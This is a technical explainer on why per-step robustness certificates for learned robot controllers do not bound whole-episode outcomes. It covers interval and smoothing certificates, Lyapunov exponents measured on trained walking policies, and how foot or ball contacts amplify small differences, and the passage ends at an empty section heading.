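# Why tiny action differences change whole episodes in chaotic and contact-rich control

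## What does a per-step guarantee on a robot's actions promise?

A learned robot controller is a program, usually a neural network, that reads the robot's sensors many times a second and sets the motors each time. Sensors are never exact, so engineers want to know how much a small reading error can change the motor commands. For many networks, they can now prove that an error up to a given size changes the command by at most a certain amount. This proof covers only a single moment, but people care about later outcomes, such as whether the robot is still upright at the end of a walk or still holding the object it picked up. A tiny early difference can determine the outcome in chaotic motion, which stays bounded while nearly identical runs separate exponentially, and in motion where feet or fingers keep making and breaking contact.

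Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed the starting torso angle of a simulated two-legged walker by less than a thousandth of a degree. The total reward varied markedly from run to run, even though the controller and the physics stayed the same.

### The terms, with a walker as the example

A simulated walker moves in a vertical plane and has a torso, two legs, and a motor at each hip, knee and ankle. Its *state* is the set of positions and velocities that determine how the robot and its surroundings will move next. Here, these are the height and tilt of the torso, the six joint angles, and the rate at which each of these is changing.

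The *observation* is what the controller receives, which may be incomplete or slightly wrong. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2025) uses TOCABI, a real humanoid robot that is 1.8 metres tall and weighs 100 kilograms. The robot's controller reads body height, orientation and velocity, the angles and speeds of twelve leg joints, the walking command and its own previous output.

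An *action* is the set of motor commands for one step: six numbers for the simulated walker, each between −1 and 1, or twelve joint torques for TOCABI, 250 times a second. The *policy*, written π, is the rule that turns each observation into an action. If f stands for the physics, one step of the error-free motion is

s(t+1) = f( s(t), π(s(t)) ).

The policy and the physics form a *closed loop* because each action depends on the state that earlier actions produced. An *episode* is one full run of the task, which lasts 1,000 steps in Young and Pugeault's experiments. The *outcome* is whatever people judge at the end of the episode, such as the total reward, which is the sum of the scores from each step, or whether the walker fell.

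With a reading error δ(t), the policy acts on s(t) + δ(t), while the physics continues from the true state s(t). *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) uses this setup, as does much of the later work on certificates. If a walker's sensor misreads its tilt by one degree, the policy sends motor commands suited to a slightly different posture. Because of those commands, the walker's true posture at the next step can differ from what it would have been with a correct reading.

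### A bound on the change in action

Fix one state s. A *per-step certificate* for continuous actions is a proof that

‖π(s + δ) − π(s)‖ ≤ η for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here ε is the largest observation error the proof allows for, and η is the largest change in action that any such error can cause. The proof covers every error up to size ε, including one that an attacker picks on purpose, whereas testing a million errors without finding a harmful one only tells an engineer about those million. Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that controllers trained against particular attacks held up well under those attacks, but their guaranteed worst case was no better than that of ordinarily trained controllers.

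For realistic numbers, take HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner and a close relative of the walker. Albool and Shoukry (2026), in *BernBRS*, trained a controller for it with 17 inputs and six motor outputs. Their ε is 0.05 in standardized units, so every sensor may be off at once by a twentieth of its usual spread. The proven range for a motor command then has a half-width of 0.0455, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the range is centred on a knee command of 0.30, no allowed error can push that command below about 0.25 or above about 0.35. (The ordinary command need not sit in the middle of its range, so strictly η lies somewhere between 0.0455 and 0.091. The half-width is also one figure for a quantity that varies from state to state.)

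Two values of ε can also be compared only if they use the same norm and units. Albool and Shoukry let all 17 readings be wrong by the full 0.05 at once. Other certificates limit the Euclidean length of the combined error, and by that measure Albool and Shoukry's worst case is about 0.21 from the true reading.

When a policy chooses its actions at random, the certificate has to compare probabilities. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability the policy gives to any set of actions when it sees the wrong observation instead of the true one. The
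paper takes the maximum of this distance over all observation errors up to ε.

An older, stricter form of the guarantee applies to policies that choose from a short list of actions, such as "push left" and "push right". *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines the certificate for such a policy as the largest error size within which the chosen action provably stays the same. In the notation above, η is exactly zero. *Breaking the Barrier* (Sun, Gao and Weng, 2024) points out that this is generally impossible for continuous actions, because a policy whose output varies smoothly with its input will usually shift a little whenever the input does. The paper instead proves an "action bound", which is the ε-to-η statement again.

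### Proof by pushing intervals through the network

The most direct way to find η is to replace each sensor reading with an interval and carry the intervals through the network. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights W, adds constants b, and applies a function to the result. If the input intervals have centres μ and radii r, the weighted sums have centres Wμ + b and radii |W|r, where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. If the function is increasing, it maps the ends of each interval to the ends of the new one.

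In a toy network, the inputs are a torso tilt of 0.10 and a rate of change of −0.20, each with an error of up to 0.05. One hidden unit weights them by 2 and −1. Without error, its sum is 2 × 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.40. The errors can shift the sum by up to 2 × 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.15, so it lies between 0.25 and 0.55. Applying tanh gives a range of roughly 0.245 to 0.501, and multiplying by an output weight of 0.3 gives a motor command between 0.073 and 0.150. The command without error is 0.114, so the largest possible change is about 0.041, which is η for this state.

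The computed range always contains the true outputs, but it is often too wide. Suppose a second hidden unit computes exactly the same value and enters the output with weight −0.3. The two contributions cancel, so the true command is always zero. Interval arithmetic treats the units as independent and returns a range of about ±0.077. In a large network, this excess width can grow from layer to layer. Finding the exact set of outputs instead is NP-hard, even for networks built from the simplest common unit, the ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Wendl and colleagues use zonotopes, which are like boxes but can be slanted, to track some of the dependence between units.

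The other remedy is to train the network to produce narrow intervals. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), interval propagation is at the core of all recent leading methods of certified training. Those methods mostly train classifiers to keep giving the correct label when the input changes slightly. A walking policy has no labels, so Albool and Shoukry took an ordinary trial-and-error training method and added a penalty on the squared width of each motor's interval, averaged over the six motors and the observations in the batch. They gradually raised both ε and the penalty's weight from zero between steps 100,000 and 600,000 of a million training steps.

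Training has to balance the penalty against the reward, because a policy that always issued the same command would have η = 0 but would never take a stride. Albool and Shoukry's controller still earned a return of 4,339 ± 386 over ten fresh episodes, after a sweep of nineteen training runs to set the learning rate and the penalty. Wendl and colleagues, who penalize the size of the action set in a similar way, could verify their controllers against errors up to nine times larger than the other training methods allowed. They also report that their most robust quadrotor controller climbed to its target more slowly.

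A related approach limits the policy's steepness everywhere. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) calls a policy Lipschitz-constrained if, for some constant K, the action never changes by more than K times the change in observation. Then η = Kε at every state. Shin and colleagues get such a bound by dividing each layer's weights by the largest factor by which that layer can stretch its input. They did this to stop motors from vibrating, not to certify the policy, and they only estimate the stretching factor. Their estimate comes from a quick iteration that approaches the true value from below, so a strict proof would need a guaranteed upper bound instead.

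### Proof by averaging over noise

*CROP* uses a different method, which doesn't require looking inside the network. Its policies come from a Q-function, a network that scores each available action by the future reward it should bring. Wu and colleagues add random Gaussian noise of spread σ to the observation many times, average the resulting scores, and choose the action with the highest average. Averaging smooths the scores, so they cannot change quickly as the observation changes, even if the original network's scores do. If the best action's average is clearly higher than the second best, a small error in the observation cannot change which action is chosen.

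Sun and colleagues use a version with votes that is easier to compute by hand. Each noisy copy of the observation votes for one action. If the winner gets a share p₁ and the runner-up p₂, the action provably stays the same for every error of Euclidean length up to

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.1 and a vote of 90% to 10%, R is about 0.13. The vote has a practical advantage over averaged scores, whose certificate depends on the full range of values the network can produce. Wu and colleagues had to estimate that range from samples. In an example that Sun and colleagues work out, the same two scores give a radius of 0.086 if the range runs from −3.5 to 3.5, and only 0.007 if it runs from −10 to 10. An estimate that is too narrow overstates the guarantee.

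For continuous actions, Sun and colleagues replace the vote with a median. The controller computes the walker's knee command for many noisy copies of the observation and uses the middle value. If the observation is then off by σ, the new median must lie between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the original commands. On a simulated walker, the proven half-spread of the action per unit of observation error ranged from about 1.1 for the steadiest of their own policies to 8.7 for the loosest. At ε = 0.1, that gives an η of roughly 0.11 or 0.87. The larger bound is valid but barely limits the action, because a single motor's command could swing across most of its range if that motor took up the whole bound.

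These proofs rest on a finite number of noisy samples, so they hold with a stated level of confidence, whereas interval proofs hold with certainty. They also apply only to the averaged policy. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), which studies teams of agents that plan routes around one another, reports a mean certified radius of 0.207 for its most strongly certified policies. But running any of its policies with averaging cut the success rate to about 65% even without attacks. The policy it proposes for actual use therefore runs without averaging, so the certificate does not cover that policy and serves only as a check on smoothness.

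### One step and a whole episode

Suppose the walker has a valid certificate, with some small η, at every state it visits. One episode, s(0), s(1), s(2) and so on, has no sensor errors, and another, s′(0), s′(1), s′(2) and so on, does. Both start in the same state, so their first actions differ by at most η. At the second step the walkers are in different states. The certificate at s′(1) bounds the distance between π(s′(1) + δ(1)) and π(s′(1)), the actions for that one state with and without the sensor error. Comparing the two walkers' actions also requires the distance between π(s′(1)) and π(s(1)), which the certificate does not bound. It also has no term for the physics f, which turns a difference in action into a difference in motion. By step 500 one walker may be in mid-stride and the other on the ground, even though the certificate held at every step.

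Safety is a property of the whole episode, and researchers in this area have treated guarantees on single actions and on whole episodes as separate targets from the start. *CROP* had one criterion for single actions and another for a lower bound on total reward. In the same year, Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certified total reward directly while allowing individual actions to change. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) also bounds an episode's reward from below, again for a policy averaged over noise.

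Proofs that track the physics itself have been more limited. Wendl and colleagues compute a set containing every state that a pendulum or a simple quadrotor model could reach under sensor error, which gives a guaranteed worst case for the whole run. They call such a bound "currently out of reach" for the walkers and runners commonly used in this field, which are simulated in MuJoCo. Albool and Shoukry track one of these runners, HalfCheetah, through the closed loop for up to 20 steps, but they replace the simulator with a linear approximation around a recorded path.

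## How fast do two nearly identical episodes drift apart?

Suppose two identical walkers run the same policy, and a sensor error at the first step leaves one walker's torso tilted a ten-thousandth of a radian further than the other's. Both get exact readings from then on. How that difference changes over the episode depends on what each step of the closed loop does to it.

If two states differ by a small amount d, the states one step later differ by about J·d, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the closed-loop step f(s, π(s)):

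J = ∂f/∂s + (∂f/∂a)(∂π/∂s).

Here ∂f/∂s is the effect of a slightly different posture with the same motor commands, ∂f/∂a is the effect of a slightly different command, and ∂π/∂s is the steepness of the policy. A per-step certificate applies only to ∂π/∂s. Even a perfectly flat policy would leave ∂f/∂s, which usually makes differences grow for an upright body.

Over an episode, one such matrix after another multiplies the difference. One step may triple it and the next may halve it. The *maximal Lyapunov exponent*, λ, is the average rate of this growth per step, measured on a logarithmic scale:

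λ = lim(t→∞) lim(d(0)→0) (1/t) · ln( d(t) / d(0) ),

where d(t) is the size of the difference after t steps. As long as the difference stays small, this gives the approximation

d(t) ≈ d(0) · e^(λt).

With λ = 0.1, a difference grows by about 10.5% per step and doubles every seven steps. With λ = −0.1, it halves every seven steps.

*Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026) points out that the definition must shrink the starting difference to zero before taking t to infinity. Two walkers' joints can only be so far apart, so for any fixed starting difference the ratio d(t)/d(0) has a ceiling. Dividing the logarithm of that ceiling by an ever larger t would give zero for every bounded motion. Shrinking the starting difference first keeps the two runs close together for the whole time over which their growth rate is averaged.

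A state made of N numbers has N exponents, λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λ_N, and λ is the largest. The motion deforms a tiny ball of states around the walker's true state into an ellipsoid whose axes grow or shrink at these N rates. *Predictability*, a review of error growth in physics by Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, explains why the largest rate matters most. A typical small error has some component along the fastest-growing axis, and that component soon outweighs the rest, so in the long run it makes little difference whether the error began in the torso or in a knee.

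### A one-line example

The map x → 3.9x(1−x) turns one number between 0 and 1 into another. Each step multiplies a small difference by the size of the derivative, |3.9 − 7.8x|. The first six values starting from x = 0.2 are 0.2, 0.624, 0.915, 0.303, 0.824 and 0.566, and the factors at those values are 2.34, 0.97, 3.24, 1.53, 2.53 and 0.51. Their product is about 14.6, so a difference of one millionth grows to about 15 millionths after six steps, even though it shrinks in two of them. The natural logarithm of the factors averages 0.45 per step.

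Over a long run the average settles slightly higher. *Measuring Chaos*, a chapter of an online textbook, lists 0.7095 for this map in base-2 logarithms. Multiplying by ln 2 ≈ 0.693 gives λ ≈ 0.49 per step. The conversion also holds for the related map x → 4x(1−x). The same chapter lists its exponent as 1, and *Describing chaotic systems* (2024) computed 0.6932 with natural logarithms, which is ln 2 to within rounding.

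The *predictability horizon* is the time at which the difference becomes as large as the motion itself. Setting d(0)·e^(λt) equal to the size of the motion, L, and solving for t gives

t ≈ (1/λ) · ln( L / d(0) ).

For a difference of one millionth in a quantity that ranges over about one unit, the logarithm is 13.8, and 13.8 / 0.49 is about 28 steps. Starting from one billionth gives 42 steps. Measuring a thousand times more accurately adds only 14 steps of prediction, because the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the accuracy, divided by λ.

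The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is better understood as a unit for measuring the prediction horizon than as the horizon itself. In one Lyapunov time a difference grows only by a factor of e, about 2.7, so a difference of one millionth would still be less than three millionths. The horizon in this example is nearly 14 Lyapunov times. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) instead gives one Lyapunov time as the horizon beyond which predictions lose their meaning, which for the map would be two steps.

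### Why the growth stops

The map keeps every value between 0 and 1, so two sequences can never be more than one unit apart. It does this by folding the interval, which can bring distant points together while close neighbours continue to separate. For example, both 0.2 and 0.8 go to 0.624. Once the difference grows to about the size of the interval, the two sequences behave like unrelated ones, sometimes near each other and sometimes not.

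Wernecke, Sándor and Gros (2019), in *Chaos in time delay systems, an educational review*, measured how nearby runs separate in the Mackey–Glass equation, a standard example of feedback with a delay. They started pairs of runs either 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻⁴ apart and averaged the distance over 100 pairs. In the chaotic settings, the final distance was roughly the size of the whole motion for both starting distances. In the regular setting, it stayed proportional to the initial distance. Halving a robot's initial error therefore halves the eventual effect if its motion is regular, but only delays the effect by ln 2/λ steps if its motion is chaotic, where λ is the exponential growth rate of the error per step.

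λ can be positive both for folded motion and for motion that runs away. To tell them apart, Young and Pugeault also use the sum of all the exponents, which is the rate at which the volume of the small ball grows. They call a system stable if λ and the sum are both negative, chaotic if λ is positive and the sum is negative, and unstable if both are positive. In the chaotic case, the ball gets longer in at least one direction while its volume shrinks toward zero, as happens when trajectories separate inside a confined region.

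A negative sum of Lyapunov exponents suggests that the motion stays bounded but doesn't prove it. For example, if every step doubles one positive number and divides another by ten, the exponents are ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and −ln 10 ≈ −2.30. Their sum is negative, but the first number grows without limit. Boffetta and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the motion stays in a bounded region. For a walker, joint limits, gravity and the floor keep the posture bounded whatever the exponents are. Its position along the track can keep increasing, but that alone doesn't change how it moves.

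### How to estimate the exponent

No simulation can take either limit. A simple substitute is to run two episodes from states 10⁻⁴ apart and divide the logarithm of the total growth in their difference by the number of steps, but this underestimates λ on long runs because the difference stops growing. If λ is 0.16, the difference reaches size one in fewer than 60 steps and stays around there. After 1,000 steps the calculation gives ln(10,000)/1,000 ≈ 0.009, and it would give much the same answer if λ were 0.05 or 0.5.

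The usual remedy is a procedure that always keeps the difference small. Giancarlo Benettin and colleagues published it around 1980, and Skokos (2008) calls it the "standard method" in *The Lyapunov Characteristic Exponents and their computation*. With Young and Pugeault's settings, it works as follows.

1. Perturb. Take a starting state and make one copy for each number in it, shifting that number by 10⁻⁴. The simulated walker has 18 numbers in its state, so it gets 18 copies.
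2. Advance. Run the original and all the copies through the closed loop for 10 steps.
3. Measure. Subtract the original's state from each copy's state to get the difference vectors v₁, v₂ and so on. Record how many times longer v₁ has become.
4. Orthonormalise. Keep the direction of v₁. Remove from v₂ the part that lies along v₁, record the length of what remains, and treat the other vectors in the same way, each time removing the parts along all earlier ones. Then rescale every vector to 10⁻⁴.
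5. Repeat. Add the rescaled vectors to the original's current state and go on from there, for 100 rounds in all. The average logarithm of the recorded growth factors, divided by the 10 steps in a round, gives the exponents.

In a small example with two vectors, lengths are in units of the initial shift, and a round of 10 steps turns the vectors into v₁ = (5, 0) and v₂ = (3, 0.1). The first growth factor is 5, which contributes (ln 5)/10 ≈ 0.161 per step. Removing the part of v₂ along v₁ leaves (0, 0.1), which contributes (ln 0.1)/10 ≈ −0.230 per step. The sum, −0.069 per step, is negative because the area the vectors span shrinks from 1 to 0.5, even though both vectors grow longer. Without the removal, both vectors would soon point in nearly the same direction and the second exponent would be lost.

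Finding λ alone takes one copy and rescaling, with no removal step. Another variant uses no copies and multiplies the difference vectors by the matrices J. These vectors never saturate, because the calculation treats them as infinitesimal, but they can grow beyond the largest number a computer can store. *Bridging entanglement dynamics and chaos in semiclassical systems* (2020) explains that this variant therefore needs regular rescaling too.

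Young and Pugeault used rounds of 10 steps, which are short enough that the difference stays far smaller than a stride. At λ = 0.16, it grows about fivefold in a round, from 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴. They also varied the number of rounds from 1 to 100 and the number of starting states from 1 to 20, and found that the estimates had settled by the upper end of both ranges.

### Exponents of trained policies

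Young and Pugeault describe their work as the first to use the full set of exponents to measure chaos under trained neural-network policies. They took seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated control problems. In Pointmass, the policy steers a point to a target. In Cartpole Balance, it moves a cart to keep a pole upright, and in Cartpole Swingup, it must first swing the pole up. The other four tasks are Walker Stand, Walker Walk, Walker Run and Cheetah Run.

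For each task, the researchers trained policies with three methods. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) and TD3 learn directly from recorded experience, while Dreamer V3 first learns a model of the environment and then trains the policy on runs the model predicts. They used three random seeds for each combination of task and method, which gave 63 policies. All three methods earned far more reward than a controller that takes no actions. For every policy, the researchers ran Benettin's procedure over 1,000 steps from 20 starting states.

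On Pointmass and the two cart-pole tasks, SAC and TD3 gave negative exponents, so a slightly displaced cart returns to the course it would have followed. Dreamer V3 gave positive exponents on these simple tasks. On every walker and cheetah task, all three methods gave a positive λ and a negative sum of exponents. The following table lists Dreamer V3's average reward, out of a possible 1,000, and its exponents. The last column shows the horizon calculated from the formula for a difference of 10⁻⁴ and a motion of size one.

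| Task (Dreamer V3) | Total reward | λ per step | Horizon in steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pointmass | 869.5 | 0.0326 | 283 |
| Cartpole Balance | 978.6 | 0.0249 | 370 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 781.4 | 0.0149 | 618 |
| Walker Stand | 973.0 | 0.1688 | 55 |
| Walker Walk | 948.6 | 0.1614 | 57 |
| Walker Run | 646.3 | 0.1345 | 68 |
| Cheetah Run | 737.7 | 0.0337 | 273 |

On Walker Walk, the horizon is ln(10,000)/0.1614 ≈ 57 steps, or about 6% of an episode. The size of the motion is the least certain input, because the state mixes metres, radians and speeds. If two unrelated walking states typically differed by 10 in these mixed units instead of 1, the horizon would be 71 steps. The exponent does not depend on this choice, because a constant factor in d(t) has a negligible effect after division by a large enough t.

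These horizons are right only if the exponents are per step. If they were per round of 10 steps, the horizons would be ten times longer. Young and Pugeault's formula divides by t, the index of the environment step, which supports the per-step reading. Their torso-angle experiment also fits that reading, because runs under a SAC policy on Walker Walk were clearly apart after 50 steps. Growth at a rate of 0.1 or 0.2 per ten steps would have left them practically identical by then.

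High reward does not stop nearly identical episodes from drifting apart. Walker Stand has the second-highest reward in the table and the largest exponent. The passive controller had λ = 0 in all the environments, and Young and Pugeault conclude that the learned policies themselves affect stability. This comparison is imperfect because a walker with idle motors collapses, and a body lying still on the floor has little opportunity to amplify differences. (Differences can still persist when the exponent is zero, since a collapsed walker that starts a millimetre further along the floor may well stay a millimetre further along.) Cartpole Balance gives better evidence that the policy affects stability, because the same cart and pole have a negative exponent under SAC and TD3 and a positive one under Dreamer V3.

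More recent measurements support this. *GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026) measured ordinary policies again as baselines for a fine-tuning method, this time using the matrices J and 100 starting states. With SAC, the exponent was 0.0661 ± 0.0170 on Walker Walk and 0.2058 ± 0.0371 on Humanoid Run, which has a more complex simulated body. The horizons for a difference of 10⁻⁴ are about 139 and 45 steps, respectively. Episodes of the SAC walker drift apart less than half as fast as those of the Dreamer V3 walker in the earlier experiments, though some of that gap may come from the newer simulator and the different estimation method.

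A policy can have a small exponent and still perform badly. In the same data, policies trained on Humanoid Walk with PPO, another common method, had an exponent of only 0.0117, compared with 0.1918 for SAC. But the PPO policies had essentially failed to learn to walk, earning a reward of 27.6 compared with 919.6 for SAC.

### When the reward separates too

Two walkers can be at different points of their stride while earning equal rewards, so Young and Pugeault also computed an exponent for the sequence of rewards. It was negative on Pointmass and both cart-pole tasks and positive on all the walker and cheetah tasks.

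Under Dreamer V3, the simple tasks had a positive state exponent but a negative reward exponent. The cart and pole never settled into one position, but they kept moving within a region where the reward was high. Chaotic motion can therefore still produce a dependable score. The reward exponent is less rigorous than λ because one reward does not determine the next, so the sequence of rewards is not a dynamical system of its own. The reward exponent is best taken as a measured growth rate.

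Young and Pugeault took a SAC policy for Walker Walk and shifted the starting state in one fixed direction by varying amounts. As the shift grew, the total reward jumped up and down instead of falling smoothly. The policy performed well on average, but its worst episodes started from almost the same states as good ones.

A theorem by Wang, Herbert and Gao, which Young and Pugeault cite, describes a similar roughness when the policy's parameters change instead of the starting state. Let γ be the discount factor, a number slightly below one that multiplies a reward's weight for each step of delay. If λ is below −ln γ, later rewards lose weight faster than differences grow, and the expected discounted reward changes at most in proportion to the parameter change. If λ is larger, the theorem only bounds the change by a constant times the parameter change raised to the power α = −ln γ/λ. These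 experiments use γ = 0.99, so −ln γ is about 0.01, and every walker exponent in the table is more than ten times that. On Walker Walk, α is about 0.06, so making the parameter change ten thousand times smaller would lower the bound by less than half.

### What the exponent leaves out

Because λ is a long-run average, differences can grow much faster or slower over any particular stretch. The torso-angle experiment may be an example. Its largest shift in the starting angle was 5 × 10⁻⁴ degrees, or about 9 × 10⁻⁶ radians. At the rate of 0.0661 per step later measured for SAC on Walker Walk, a difference that small would take about 175 steps to reach size one, but the runs separated after 50. Reaching size one in 50 steps would require a rate of 0.23. The mismatch is not conclusive, because the two figures come from different policies and reward curves can look different well before the states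 are a full unit apart. But an episode's opening steps, before the walker settles into a gait, could easily amplify errors more than steady walking does.

Boffetta and colleagues measured this kind of variation in the Lorenz system, three equations derived from a model of heated fluid. With one setting of the heating parameter, λ was 0.90, and errors took an average of 10.8 time units to reach a fixed tolerance, with a standard deviation of 1.8. With stronger heating, λ was 1.18, the average time was 8.2 and the standard deviation was 4.4. In the second case, calm stretches alternate with bursts, and some errors stay small for several times the average time. Two robots with the same λ could also differ in how much this time varies, and planning would be much harder for the one with bursts.

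The exponent also applies only to infinitesimal differences. Once a difference is noticeable, its growth can slow sharply. Boffetta and colleagues construct an extreme case in which a point rotates steadily in a plane while a chaotic variable nudges it with a strength of 10⁻⁵. The combined system has an exponent of ln 2, and an initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ makes the chaotic variable unpredictable after about 33 steps, as that exponent implies. The error in the rotating point is then still only about 10⁻⁵. From there it grows like the square root of time, so it takes on the order of ten billion steps to reach size one.

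Small air currents also give the atmosphere a large exponent, but forecasts of large weather systems remain useful for about ten days. According to *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, the exponent in turbulence likewise reflects the fastest motions, not the large ones people usually want to predict. In a walker, a fast tremor in one ankle could set λ while the path of the torso stays predictable for much longer.

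*An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* deals with this by making the exponent depend on the size of the difference, δ. The researcher times how long a difference takes to grow from δ to rδ, for instance to double, and sets λ(δ) = ln r divided by the average time. The horizon is then

T = ∫ d(ln δ′) / λ(δ′), taken from the initial error to the largest error one can accept.

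If λ(δ) is the same at all sizes, this reduces to the earlier formula. If large differences grow more slowly than small ones, the horizon is longer.

Finally, a positive exponent can come from an *unstable equilibrium*, a position that a body can hold only as long as nothing disturbs it. A pole about a metre long, standing exactly upright with a little friction at its hinge, is not chaotic. It stays still, and after a push it falls over once and comes to rest. But its exponents are roughly 2.9 and −3.4 per second, so it would count as chaotic by their signs alone, since the larger is positive and the sum is negative. For the walkers, Young and Pugeault also plotted trajectories that started 10⁻⁴ apart, and these kept moving and stayed different, as chaotic motion should.

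An upright body can have exponents of opposite signs depending on whether the calculation includes the policy's reaction. *Bellman Meets Lyapunov* (Shah, Chung and colleagues, 2026) leaves the reaction out, which amounts to dropping the term (∂f/∂a)(∂π/∂s) from J. It then trains policies to reach states where the sum of the positive exponents is as large as possible. The policies learned to balance single, double and triple pendulums at 99% of the way from hanging to fully upright, averaged over the last tenth of the episodes and ten seeds. Uncorrected errors grow fastest in the upright position, but a policy that corrects them can hold a pole there with a negative closed-loop exponent, as SAC and TD3 did on Cartpole Balance.

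All these calculations assume that a small change in the state leads to a proportionally small change one step later. Wernecke and colleagues caution that the standard estimation methods suit smooth systems and that other systems usually need their own methods. A walker's motion is smooth while its foot is in the air, but not when the foot hits the floor.

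## What does contact add to ordinary instability?

When a walker's foot lands, its downward speed drops to zero almost at once and the floor starts to push back, so different equations describe the leg's motion. The *contact mode* is the list of which surfaces are touching and whether each one sticks or slides. Motion is smooth within a mode. The mode switches when a foot lands, lifts off or begins to slip, and a landing also makes velocities jump.

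A system with n possible contacts has 2ⁿ modes, because each contact is either open or closed (Pace and Burden, 2016, *Decoupled limbs yield differentiable trajectory outcomes through intermittent contact*). A walker that can touch the floor with the heel and toe of each foot has four possible contacts and 16 modes, or 81 if sticking and sliding count separately.

For small differences, the order of the modes matters more than their number. If two nearby runs pass through the same sequence of modes, the final state varies smoothly with the starting state, so a small difference has a definite growth factor. The final state generally jumps if the sequences differ. *Piecewise-differentiable trajectory outcomes in mechanical systems subject to unilateral constraints* (2016) treats both facts as well known and studies the conditions under which the jumps disappear.

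### Rounded surfaces spread paths apart

Suppose a tiny ball flies straight at the centre of a fixed ball of radius R, and a second tiny ball flies parallel to it, a small distance δ to one side. The second ball hits the surface at a point where it is tilted by an angle of δ/R. Tilting a mirror turns the reflected ray by twice the tilt, and a bounce without energy loss works the same way, so the two rebounds differ in direction by 2δ/R. After a further distance d, the offset has grown to

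δ′ = δ · (1 + 2d/R).

With d = 1 m and R = 5 cm, the factor is 41. Four such collisions multiply an offset by 41⁴, or about 2.8 million, so 18 nanometres becomes 5 centimetres. (The true figure is about 3.0 million, because the paths are already diverging when they reach the second ball.) Under the Dreamer V3 policy on Walker Walk, where λ = 0.1614, a difference takes 23 steps to grow by a factor of 41.

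The growth comes from the obstacle's curvature. *Hyperbolicity of Billiards* compares a round obstacle to a defocusing mirror and gives the general factor as 1 + 2d/(R sin φ), where φ is the angle between the path and the surface. A hit at 30 degrees gives a factor of 81, compared with 41 for a head-on hit. A flat wall has infinite R, so its factor is 1 and it adds no growth.

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) applies the same geometry to three round disks on a level, frictionless board. With disks of 2 cm radius standing 5 cm apart, the offset grows at least fivefold per bounce. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom reaches 2.4 cm, more than a disk's radius. Heninger also notes that professional players mostly avoid this part of the table. They catch the ball with a flipper and aim it up a ramp, which keeps it where they can predict its path.

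Errors usually grow less than this in robot tasks. If a part moves only 1 cm after touching a fingertip with a 5 cm radius, the growth factor is 1.4, and real contacts also lose energy. The pinball figures apply better to thrown or kicked objects than to objects in a closed hand.

### Contact comes early or late

Even on a flat floor, a small difference in height changes when contact happens. For a short time, one foot is already on the floor while the other is still falling, and different forces act on them. The *saltation matrix*, Ξ, accounts for this. It converts a small difference just before a mode switch into the difference just after it. Kong, Payne and colleagues (2023), in *Saltation Matrices*, give a formula that, for a floor that doesn't move, reduces to

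Ξ = DR + (F⁺ − DR·F⁻) · Dh / (Dh·F⁻).

Here h is the height above the floor, and R is the reset, which turns the state just before impact into the state just after. F⁻ and F⁺ are the rates at which the state changes before and after the impact, and D is the derivative with respect to the state. The term DR accounts for entering the reset from a slightly different state, and the rest of the formula accounts for the impact happening at a slightly different time.

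A ball that bounces straight up and down makes the formula concrete. Its state is its height z and upward velocity. It hits the floor at speed v and rebounds at speed e·v, where e is the coefficient of restitution. *iLQR for Piecewise-Smooth Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (2021) works out the matrix for this case. With gravity g and no other force, small differences in height and velocity become

δz′ = −e·δz,
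δv′ = ((1 + e)·g/v)·δz − e·δv.

If e = 0.8 and v = 2 m/s, a second ball falling at the same velocity but 1 mm higher lands half a millisecond later. By then the first ball has risen 0.8 mm, so the second ball is now the lower one (δz′ = −0.8 mm). It also rebounds 8.8 mm/s faster than the first ball is moving at that moment, because it sped up for longer before its bounce while gravity was already slowing the first. The reset's derivative alone would leave the second ball 1 mm higher, with no difference in velocity.

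During that half millisecond, one ball is falling at 2 m/s and the other is rising at about 1.6 m/s, so their velocities differ by about 3.6 m/s. A smaller original offset would shorten the interval but not reduce this difference. A controller that reads its sensors every 4 milliseconds, like TOCABI's, would take a reading during such a half-millisecond interval in about one landing out of eight.

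The timing term also matters in practice. iLQR is a planning method that uses derivatives of the motion to improve a sequence of motor commands step by step. *iLQR for Piecewise-Smooth Hybrid Dynamical Systems* compares a version that uses the full matrix with one that uses only DR, which leaves out the timing term. On a bouncing-ball task whose best solution has three bounces, both versions started from a three-bounce guess. The full version reached an objective value of 0.536 (lower is better), while the DR-only version failed to converge and ended at 19.6. In all the bouncing-ball trials, the DR-only version never converged on a plan that kept a bounce.

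Lift-off, by comparison, leaves every difference unchanged. The floor's force fades to zero before the foot leaves, so the equations before and after agree at the moment of the switch, and Ξ is the identity matrix.

One can still compute Lyapunov exponents for motion with impacts by inserting a Ξ for each impact into the product of matrices that describes the smooth motion. But the formula for Ξ divides by Dh·F⁻, which for the ball is the impact velocity. The factor that turns a height difference into a velocity difference is therefore a hundred times larger at an impact speed of 2 cm/s than at 2 m/s, and it grows without limit as the impact speed approaches zero.

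### When a small difference changes the contact mode

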